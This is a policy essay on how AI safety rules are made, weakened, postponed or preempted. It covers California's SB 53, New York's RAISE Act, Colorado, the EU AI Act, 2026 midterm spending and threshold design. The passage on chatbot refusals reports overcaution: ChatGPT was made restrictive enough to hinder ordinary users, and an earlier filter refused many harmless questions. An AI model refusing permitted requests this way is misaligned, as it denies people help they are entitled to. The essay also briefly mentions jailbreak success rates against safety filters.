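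The draft's three-year pause is shorter than the ten years the House had approved, but longer than the whole period between Biden's order and the draft. In that period, the federal government created and abolished its reporting duties, and Colorado passed, delayed and replaced its law. If a state rule were put on hold for three years, the models it described might be obsolete by the time it returned.

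A Senate draft followed in September, and in late November members of the House proposed keeping state laws that are stronger than the federal standard. Their approach would treat the federal standard as a minimum, unlike the 1966 vehicle safety law, which did not let states go further. None of the proposals had become law by the start of December 2026.

The proposals have narrowed from a ten-year ban on state AI rules, to a three-year override, to a federal minimum that states may exceed. This may reflect the Senate's near-unanimous vote, or only that different members wrote each proposal. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the later drafts also include federal provisions on AI alongside the limits on the states.

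### California's veto and the law that followed

An override of rules on AI development would most affect state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California tried to pass the first of these laws in 2024.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or comparable harm, write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

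Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it never took effect, though it sometimes appears in lists of AI rules that governments have undone. It shows how hard such a rule can be to enact, but has little bearing on how long one would last. Its main legacy is the bill that replaced it, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Legislators drew on a report by a group of experts Newsom had appointed to advise on frontier models, and he signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

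SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
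- They may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not impose a general duty of reasonable care or require outside audits or a shutdown switch. Developers may choose their own safety measures, but they can be penalized for failing to carry out the ones they have published.

California has so far added to SB 53 instead of cutting it back. Mills reports that in 2026 the state became the first to certify independent organisations that can verify companies' safety claims. On September 18 Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend further measures, which Mills expects to include outside evaluators and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The order is less secure than a statute because Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and the next governor could revoke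 it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. New York governors often bargain this way because they can threaten to veto a bill that has already passed. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, brought the text close to SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must still publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California normally requires. The amended act also creates an office in the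 state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The act's duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law.

Developers will face similar duties in two large states, so SB 53 is less isolated than Colorado's 2024 law, which no other state had copied in full. It is uncertain whether this also makes the two states' laws more durable, because a single act of Congress could override both.

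### Which methods governments used most

| Rule | What happened | Who acted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revocation, January 2025 | President | A voluntary testing body and rules for the government's own use of AI |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Postponement, August 2025 | Legislature and governor | All its duties, due five months later |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Non-enforcement, from April 2026 | Attorney General | The text of the law |
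| Colorado's 2024 law | Repeal and narrower replacement, May 2026 | Legislature and governor | Disclosure, data correction and human review, from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Narrowing, from December 2025 | Governor and legislature | Safety plans and incident reports, from January 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponement, July 2026 | EU institutions | The duties, due 12 to 16 months later |
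| State AI laws in general | Attempted preemption, 2025 and 2026 | Members of Congress and the president | The laws, apart from changes the states made themselves |

Postponement was the most common method. Colorado used it in 2025 and again in 2026, when the replacement law delayed the remaining duties by another six months, and the European Union used it once. Narrowing came second, in Colorado and New York. The companies' reporting duties under the 2023 order were the only rule removed without a replacement, and the only one in the table that a single person could end. Preemption was attempted most often but had not succeeded.

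Delay is attractive because people who disagree about a rule's content can still agree to postpone it. In Colorado, the delay also made further changes to the law easier, because it gave the governor time to convene a working group and xAI time to sue before the duties began. The European delay may turn out differently, since its stated purpose was to allow time to finish the standards that companies need in order to comply.

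When legislators narrowed a rule, they removed duties to avoid unreasonable risk and in each case kept duties to publish plans, notify people or report incidents. Colorado dropped its duty of reasonable care, New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and California's SB 53 left out the duty of care that had been in SB 1047. Disclosure duties cost less and are easier to obey, but they prevent harm only if somebody acts on what companies disclose.

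These cases also differ from the road safety repeals in their timing. Drivers turned against the interlock after using it, whereas Colorado's employers and Europe's providers of high-risk systems opposed duties that nobody had yet enforced, based on the costs they predicted. The people the rules would have protected had no experience of them either. A rejected job applicant in Colorado never received an explanation under the 2024 law, so had no particular reason to defend it.

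These examples make AI rules look more fragile than they are, as famous repeals do for laws in general, because laws draw attention when they are changed or repealed. Colorado's law, for example, drew attention because the state kept changing it. California's training-data law, Minnesota's nudification ban and SB 53 were all still in force in late 2026, and the first two had survived an attempt to block them in court.

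## Who bears the burden of an AI safety rule and who defends it

Helmet and seat belt laws restrain millions of people for their own protection, while rules for frontier models mostly bind a few companies for the benefit of everyone else. California's SB 53, for example, applies mainly to large developers, and the people it protects may never use their products.

The personal freedom argument that worked best for American motorcyclists is therefore of little use against such a law. Mill would have let society restrain a company to prevent harm to others, and a developer that has to publish a safety plan loses no freedom comparable to riding without a helmet. Opponents of frontier AI rules argue instead that regulation slows innovation, protects established companies from competitors, and helps China.

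The passive restraint rule is a closer precedent for AI safety rules than the helmet laws are. It applied to a small number of carmakers, and hardly any drivers had experience with airbags when the fight over it began. Public annoyance had little to do with its delay under President Nixon or its rescission under President Reagan.

If AI rules follow that precedent, pressure from companies threatens them more than public anger does, and it takes very few people to apply it. The motorcyclists needed thousands of members who could turn up at state capitols. The largest campaign against strict AI rules, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) traces $75 million of its money to four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his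 wife Anna.

AI safety rules differ most from road safety rules in the evidence their supporters can offer. NHTSA could count deaths before and after a rule, and Welsh ministers could point to a fall in casualties within 18 months. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety plan prevented, so supporters of a frontier AI rule will probably have to defend it without ever being able to show that it worked.

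### Controls that users notice

Some AI rules do affect ordinary users. From January 2027, Colorado's chatbot law will require operators to estimate users' ages, and a service that mistakes an adult for a child may ask for proof of age. If a chatbot had 100 million adult users and its software mistook 2 per cent of them for children, two million adults would have to show identification or accept a restricted service. Like the interlock, the check would burden people who had done nothing wrong.

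Britain has already tried large-scale age checks, though for websites in general rather than AI specifically. From July 25, 2025, the Online Safety Act required pornography sites and some other services to verify that visitors were adults. Proton, which sells virtual private networks (VPNs) that can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 per cent. Over 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the act, but the government replied that it had no plans to do so.

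The petition drew more signatures than the one against the 20 mph limit in Wales, but they came from less than 1 per cent of the British population, compared with about 15 per cent of the Welsh population. Age checks were also easy to evade, which may have limited the anger. Anyone could download a VPN in a minute, whereas a driver had to find and unplug a sensor to defeat the interlock. Easy evasion helps a rule avoid repeal, but it also makes the rule much less effective.

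Identity checks also carry a risk that seat belts never did, because the documents can be stolen from whoever stores or handles them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. A few incidents like this could turn the public against age checks, as stories of stranded motorists helped turn it against the seat-belt interlock.

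Users also notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. OpenAI could do this on its own because no law had imposed them, and users could blame only the company. If a statute had required the same restrictions, users would have complained to legislators, and changing the rules would have taken another statute.

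Better engineering can reduce wrongful refusals. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that block requests for help with dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless questions. If a legislature had required filters before that improvement, users would have blamed the law for those refusals.

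### How many people support AI rules and how much they care

Americans are uneasy about AI and mostly favour stricter rules for it. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In April, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

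Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters already wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy.

Far fewer people treat the subject as a priority. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. From March to September 2026, no more than 1 per cent mentioned the advance of computers and technology, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, and 13 per cent the cost of living.

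Exit polls in November seem to contradict this, since 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters often agree that a subject matters when asked about it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

The question also combined AI with data centres, which AI companies are building around the country. Seven in ten Americans oppose having one nearby, and many blame them for higher electricity bills. A voter angry about a power bill and a voter worried about dangerous models would have given the same answer, so the poll doesn't show how many people would vote to protect a testing requirement.

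The public also tends to distrust the regulator, even while supporting regulation. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in the February survey, 67 per cent of people lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Democrats had become more doubtful about the government than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern, probably because of who was president. If so, trust in a federal AI agency will change with elections, and a rule that depends on such an agency cannot count on the same defenders for long.

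Broad approval may protect AI rules as little as it protected helmet laws. So far, though, there has been no angry public opposition to AI rules. In May 2025, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted that the public would turn against AI and demand more oversight. The following year's votes on data centres fit that prediction well.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

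The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first general election in which AI groups on both sides spent heavily. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, divides the main spenders into three camps:

| Camp | Main backers | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Lost its three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
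| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

By November 6, the industry's super PACs had spent $27.9 million on candidates, less than the $44.4 million spent by the other two camps combined. These totals leave out non-profit groups that do not have to report such spending in the same way, so both sides probably spent more.

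The largest fight was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the industry did not get a winner who disagreed with him about AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on the issue.

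The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin had a reason to say so. Bores's backers also spent more than his opponents, which could also explain his rise.

A group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by that summer had won their primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (Molly White, 2026) explains how such records come about. The cryptocurrency industry's largest network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Spending on candidates who are sure to win rewards loyal politicians and makes a group look powerful.

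The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. By then Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The two groups that targeted the industry's allies claimed that all 11 candidates they opposed had lost. They counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups had opposed him, so the actual number was ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is weak evidence that the money made a difference.

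Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favourable to AI. It does not report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, so the figure alone does not show that favouring AI hurt candidates. Studying only repealed laws creates the same problem.

Voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, though most still voted for Republican candidates. Voters did not have to weigh AI against the war or the cost of living in these measures, so the results are better evidence of what they wanted than the candidate races are. However, the measures concerned buildings and did not address model testing.

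The elections' main effect was probably on what politicians fear. A super PAC can influence legislators without spending anything in their districts, as long as its threat to spend there is believable. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups after those groups' losses. The effect may not last, because Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

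### Whether AI safety belongs to one party

*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (Leicht, 2025), written before these elections, argued that AI safety had become known as a Biden-era form of tech regulation, which gave Republicans a reason to attack it, and that Democrats did not care enough to protect it. Leicht noted that few Democrats objected when the Trump administration turned away from safety.

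The repeal of the 2023 executive order supports him, since the Republican platform had promised it. The midterms offer some support too. Public First deliberately backed candidates from both parties, and most of the Republicans it backed lost, though many Republicans would have lost that year anyway.

Other evidence suggests that the label has not stuck. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on five aspects of AI policy. The average Republican and average Democrat scored similarly on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 per cent answered "about the same", the highest share for any policy area in the survey.

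Politicians' positions could still harden. Hashim thinks a strong law on frontier models is now much more likely, partly because Democrats have less need to compromise. He expects tough safety standards, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. A law that one united party passes is more likely to face repeal later, though supporters might welcome the chance to write it alone.

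The rules of Congress may protect them from this temptation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with the 56 seats that Democrats seemed able to win, they would need four Republicans to agree, and the president would have to sign. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to produce a lighter law. Safety advocates may regard that as a loss, but Republicans would find it awkward to campaign against a law Trump had signed.

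### The argument that AI rules cost lives

Safety rules can also do harm by keeping useful products off the market. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* makes this case using driverless cars. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for them and overridden some state rules. Safety advocates warned that the public would become crash test dummies, and the bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and by 2026 only ten cities had authorised driverless cars.

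Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer call the people whom a delayed technology would have saved an "invisible graveyard". They accept that the bills would not have prevented all 278,000 deaths but do not estimate how many they would have prevented. The number depends on how quickly companies could have built safe cars in 2018 if the law had allowed it. The companies' technology was much less capable then, so state rules can account for only part of the delay.

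The principle is still sound. Nobody can name the people who died because a safer car came too late, just as nobody can name the people an interlock saved. Both sides of the argument speak for such people, and neither can claim that caution does no harm.

The strength of the objection depends on what a rule requires. A developer can publish a safety plan and report incidents without delaying a product. Requiring government approval before release can delay a product for months, and if it is a medical tool, patients may die in the meantime. The stronger law that Hashim expects would therefore expose its supporters to this objection far more than SB 53 does. They would need to know how long approval takes and be ready to defend that length of time.

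### Who would defend a rule

The airbag mandate survived the 1980s because insurers had the money and a reason to sue. Several groups might defend AI rules in the same way, but the evidence that they would is uneven.

Companies that already comply with AI safety rules have done the most to defend them so far. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm early in 2026, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, and Gage puts its total by November at $40 million. No carmaker spent money like this to save the passive restraint rule in 1981. A company that already pays for safety measures gains if its rivals have to pay for them too, so its interest in keeping the rule could outlast any particular executive's beliefs.

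That interest has limits, because a developer is likely to defend duties it already meets but may resist anything stricter. Companies also change their minds. Altman called for regulation before Congress in 2023 and, by Brookings' account, told senators in May 2025 that there was no need for it. Opponents can also portray a law backed by a company as a way to shut out smaller competitors, as Leading the Future's donors already do.

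Insurers seem less likely to defend AI safety rules than they were to defend airbag rules, when they were paying for the injuries. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies, and an insurer saves nothing when a rule prevents a loss it doesn't cover. Insurers spoke out against the driverless car bills in 2017, alongside unions and trial lawyers, which shows that they will speak out when their own business is at stake. A law requiring large developers to carry insurance would give insurers a similar stake in frontier models.

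Auditors could become defenders in a similar way. California has begun certifying organisations that verify companies' safety claims, and these organisations would lose customers if the state dropped the scheme. They are too new to have defended any rule yet. Several states have moved away from compulsory audits, which suggests that auditors had little influence there.

State officials reliably defend their power to regulate AI, but not necessarily any particular rule. States have strongly resisted federal preemption, yet Colorado's attorney general, who also opposed preemption, agreed not to enforce his state's AI law.

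Bereaved families have the most moral authority among defenders of AI safety rules. In September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, testified before a Senate subcommittee. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month, and Colorado passed its own in 2026. Like the members of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, these families can name the people a rule would have helped.

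Rules against catastrophic risks have no victims' families to defend them. Leicht observes that a run of smaller accidents usually builds support for safety measures, as the accident at Three Mile Island did for opponents of nuclear power. AI might seem safe until something goes badly wrong, so its safety rules may have to survive until then without that support.

### Design choices and what they cost

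Placing duties on developers is the simplest way to avoid what happened to the interlock. A developer can test a model once, whereas a rule for users interrupts every one of them. The burden can still reach the public if a developer that fears a penalty makes its filters too strict. Legislators could guard against this by requiring developers to measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers. The larger problem is political, because companies know exactly what a rule costs them, while the people it protects may not know it exists.

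A government should test a rule on users first if it will affect them directly. NHTSA had tested the interlock only in rental cars before requiring it. A useful trial of an age check would include people who use a chatbot every day and count how many adults the check rejected, how many gave up and how many found a way around it. The trial would take months, during which the technology might change and opponents could demand more trials. A trial also cannot show whether a rule prevents rare disasters, so it can measure the burden but leave the benefit uncertain, which helps the rule's critics.

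A gradual start gives companies time to fix problems while few people are affected, as it did for carmakers with airbags. But delay endangers a rule if it brings no benefits in the meantime, as supporters of Colorado's AI law and the Affordable Care Act found. It is better to start with the parts people will notice and like. The European Union did something close to this in 2026, when it brought in its ban on fake nude images before the duties on high-risk systems.

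Exemptions work best when they address one group's serious objection and officials can easily check who qualifies, as with Britain's helmet exemption for turban wearers. An AI rule on misuse filters might exempt biologists at recognised laboratories, who need information that others could use to cause harm. Exempting anyone who claims to be doing research would defeat the rule, because attackers could make the same claim. Even the narrower exemption would burden biologists with proving who they are, and other professions would soon ask for the same treatment.

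Publishing results could make the benefits of a safety rule more visible. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state, and most people will never read one. A regulator could publish a yearly count of dangerous faults that developers found and fixed before release, with a plain account of the worst. This would give journalists and legislators something concrete to cite when somebody proposed repeal, though it would not prove that the law had saved anyone. Some details would have to stay secret, because an exact description of a flaw can help an attacker. A low count would also be ambiguous, because supporters would call it success while opponents would say that the danger had never existed.

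A rule whose effects the public doesn't notice will provoke little anger, but it will also have few public defenders. When Trump revoked the reporting duties in the 2023 order, ordinary users lost nothing they could notice. Data centres, by contrast, draw angry crowds to council meetings because people can see them and believe they are paying for them. AI safety advocates could seek support from these crowds, but Leicht warned them against allying with environmentalists over data centres, arguing that opponents would blame the safety movement for everything its allies did. The allies might also leave, since a voter who wants a lower electricity bill may be satisfied once the data centre goes elsewhere, even if nobody tests the models trained there.

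## Legal form, review and amendment of AI safety rules

When a rule's supporters lose interest, its survival depends on how hard it is for opponents to end it, which varies with the rule's legal form. A government can impose the same duty, such as testing an AI model before release, through an order, a regulation, a statute or other means, and opponents must follow a different process to undo each one.

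### Eight legal forms

The entries below describe the United States. A step is one decision by one person or body.

| Form | Time to make | Who can undo it, and in how many steps | Evidence on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days or weeks | A president, in one | The 2023 order's reporting duties lasted under 15 months |
| Agency regulation | Often a year or more | The agency, in two, with public comment in between; Congress, in three, if the rule is recent | A lawsuit revived the passive restraint rule, but Congress cancelled 22 regulations in 2025 |
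| Federal statute | Often years | House, Senate and president, in three | Congress repealed 89 major laws between 1877 and 2012 |
| Funding condition | As long as the law or grant behind it | Whoever set it; each state then decides whether to keep its own law | Most states dropped or narrowed full helmet laws after Congress lifted the penalty |
| Government purchasing terms | Weeks or months | The White House budget office, in one, for new contracts | Some duties on agencies lasted through two changes of president, others about a year |
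| Liability | Years of court cases, or one statute | A legislature, by statute; a high court, in one ruling | Colorado dropped its duty of care before enforcing it |
| State law | Months | Two chambers and a governor, in three; or Congress and the president, also in three | SB 53 is intact after a year, but Colorado replaced its law within two |
| International agreement | Years | Usually a president, in one, followed by a notice period | The country left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

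The legal forms that are quickest to make are mostly also the quickest to end. Presidents still use executive orders because the orders let them act as soon as a danger appears. In June 2026 Trump signed one that lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

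The Trump administration finalized its framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the text was still unpublished in September. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone is following an unpublished framework, so a later president could abandon it without announcing anything.

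State statutes are a partial exception to the trade-off between speed and security. California's governor signed SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction on January 7, 2025, according to the dates in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Undoing it within California would take another statute, but Congress could override it without the state's consent.

Purchasing terms are conditions that a government sets for the products it buys or uses. The nearest evidence on how long they last comes from White House instructions to federal agencies, which Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) traced through three administrations in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. Since December 2020, agencies have had to keep inventories of the AI systems they use. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people affected by AI and let them opt out, but its April 2025 replacement removed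 both of these requirements. The inventories may have lasted because they cost little and were useful to the government.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency could release a company from part of the state law by contract. The preemption proposals that Gaikwad and colleagues reviewed leave states free to set terms for their own purchases, so a state whose frontier AI law was preempted could still refuse to buy untested models. This would affect only companies that wanted the state's business.

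Funding conditions have a long record in road safety but almost none in AI. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count in which only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit safeguards.

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. It needs no agency or budget, so a hostile president cannot defund it. But a legislature can grant companies immunity, and a federal safety rule can have the same effect by accident. In 2000 an injured driver argued before the Supreme Court that her 1987 Honda should have had an airbag. The Court ruled against her, five to four, because the federal rule of 1984 had deliberately let carmakers phase in different kinds of passive restraint. A lenient federal AI standard could block lawsuits in the same way.

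*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law and later repealed it, states would have to pass their own laws again or revive the old ones, unless the repeal restored them.

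### Thresholds that go out of date

Most frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than a fixed number of computing operations. Developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed this threshold, but the threshold's relation to danger changes over time. Cheaper chips let more companies pass it, so the law comes to cover developers well behind the frontier. Better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

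The threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have aged badly, because a model had to cost more than $100 million to train as well as take more than 10^26 operations. A projection cited in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on the bill, put the cost of that much computation at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. A steady decline between those figures would be about 27.5 per cent a year. The cost would then fall below $100 million after t years, where

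155 × 0.725^t = 100, so t ≈ 1.4

After about 16 months, a developer could therefore have exceeded 10^26 operations and remained exempt. From 2027 a state agency could have exempted more models by changing the operations threshold. But it could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have brought the cheaper models back under the law.

An earlier version of the bill avoided this problem by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause under political pressure. Under the clause, however, a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply.

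### Who can change the details

A rule can keep its aim while its details change if the statute sets the duty and lets another body adjust the numbers. California, the European Union and the sponsors of the main House bill have each chosen a different body to do this.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
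| Who can change it | The legislature, by a new law | A Commerce Department official, upwards only | The European Commission, in either direction |
| Review of the threshold | Every year | At least every two years | When necessary |
| Source of technical detail | Developers' own frameworks | Agency regulations and licensed evaluators | Mainly European standards bodies |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must report by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need updating. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The department can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let a new state division update the definition itself, as a California Assembly analysis explained. If legislators ignore the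 department's reports, the threshold in SB 53 will stay at 10^26.

The European Commission can amend parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which are measures it adopts under authority that the Act gives it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above a threshold of 10^25 operations. The text in *AI Act Documents* requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. According to the *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024), the Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses, the contents of technical documentation and some of the procedures for checking compliance. Under *Chapter XI*, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can revoke these powers at any time, but measures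 already adopted remain valid.

Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though such advances are a reason to lower the threshold. The limit may reassure small developers that an agency could not extend the law to them, but it would also repeat part of SB 1047's mistake.

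An adjustable threshold lets opponents narrow a law without repealing it, because a hostile official could raise the threshold until no model qualified. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring the official to choose the level best suited to covering the models that pose catastrophic risk, take public comments, and wait at least 180 days before a change takes effect. Under the State Farm ruling, a court could also demand a reasoned explanation. A safer design would let the agency raise or lower the threshold, up to a ceiling that only Congress could raise.

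### What scheduled reviews have done so far

A review clause requires a government to evaluate a rule at set times. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. The Commission must also carry out broader evaluations in August 2028 and August 2029, and assess enforcement by August 2031.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without waiting for the broader evaluations. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the duty to review banned practices in explaining the new ban on AI nudification apps. This review clause gave legislators an established way to respond to a harm that had become widespread since they passed the Act.

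The same amendment weakened other duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. By August 2027, the Commission must identify cases in which other product safety laws make some high-risk duties unnecessary. The text in *AI Act Documents* allows this only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

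When legislators reopen a law to improve one part, opponents can seek changes to the rest. Supporters can reduce this risk by letting an agency adjust technical details, so that legislators need to reopen the law less often.

### Technical standards and severable parts

Lawmakers often leave technical detail to specialists, who can update it without a new law. The weakness of this arrangement is that the standards may be late, as the European ones were. A statute can include a fallback, such as authorising the regulator to issue temporary standards or letting companies meet a simpler version of the duty until the permanent standards are ready.

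SB 53 avoids waiting for standards by requiring large developers to have their own safety frameworks and explain how these incorporate national and international standards and accepted industry practice. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a justification for any important change within 30 days. This approach can keep pace with the technology, but it lets developers decide how strict their frameworks will be.

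The U.S. House bill would rely more on outside evaluators. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to explain how its methods would keep up with new models. The government would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete, or if models the evaluator had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the developer had ignored the evaluator's advice.

Under an unusual provision of SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. The office must withdraw this permission if the federal rule no longer qualifies. If a president weakened the federal rule below that standard, California's reporting duty would return without a vote in the legislature.

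SB 53's provisions are severable, so if a court strikes down one, the others stay in force. This is useful because companies usually challenge AI laws on specific grounds, such as compelled speech. However, severability does not protect the law against repeal. SB 53 also gives way to federal law only to the extent that federal law preempts it, so a narrow federal override would leave the rest in place.

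Good drafting may matter less than steady enforcement. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024. The experts broadly agreed that keeping AI rules up to date would depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical details or scope. The panel was small and included almost no one from industry, but American evidence is consistent with their view. In a review cited by Gaikwad and colleagues, researchers using public records could confirm agencies' implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

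### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause can win over doubtful legislators, as Britain's three-year trial of compulsory seat belts probably did. It also forces a decision. If SB 53 had an expiry date, California's legislators would have to choose whether to renew it, whereas they can ignore a report from the Department of Technology.

A short term may not be enough to get a federal override of state AI laws passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that negotiators offered to cut the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to five years, but the Senate still removed it. The June 2026 House draft had a three-year override that also covered far fewer state laws. When the sponsors turned that draft into the FRONTIER Act, they narrowed the override again, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge moved from opposition to support, Capitol Releases reports. The number of state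 laws covered may have mattered more than the expiry date.

The strongest argument against sunset clauses is that they make deadlock end a law instead of preserving it. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can block the repeal of a permanent safety law they support, but if a law has a sunset clause, 41 opponents can block its renewal even when the other 59 senators want to keep it.

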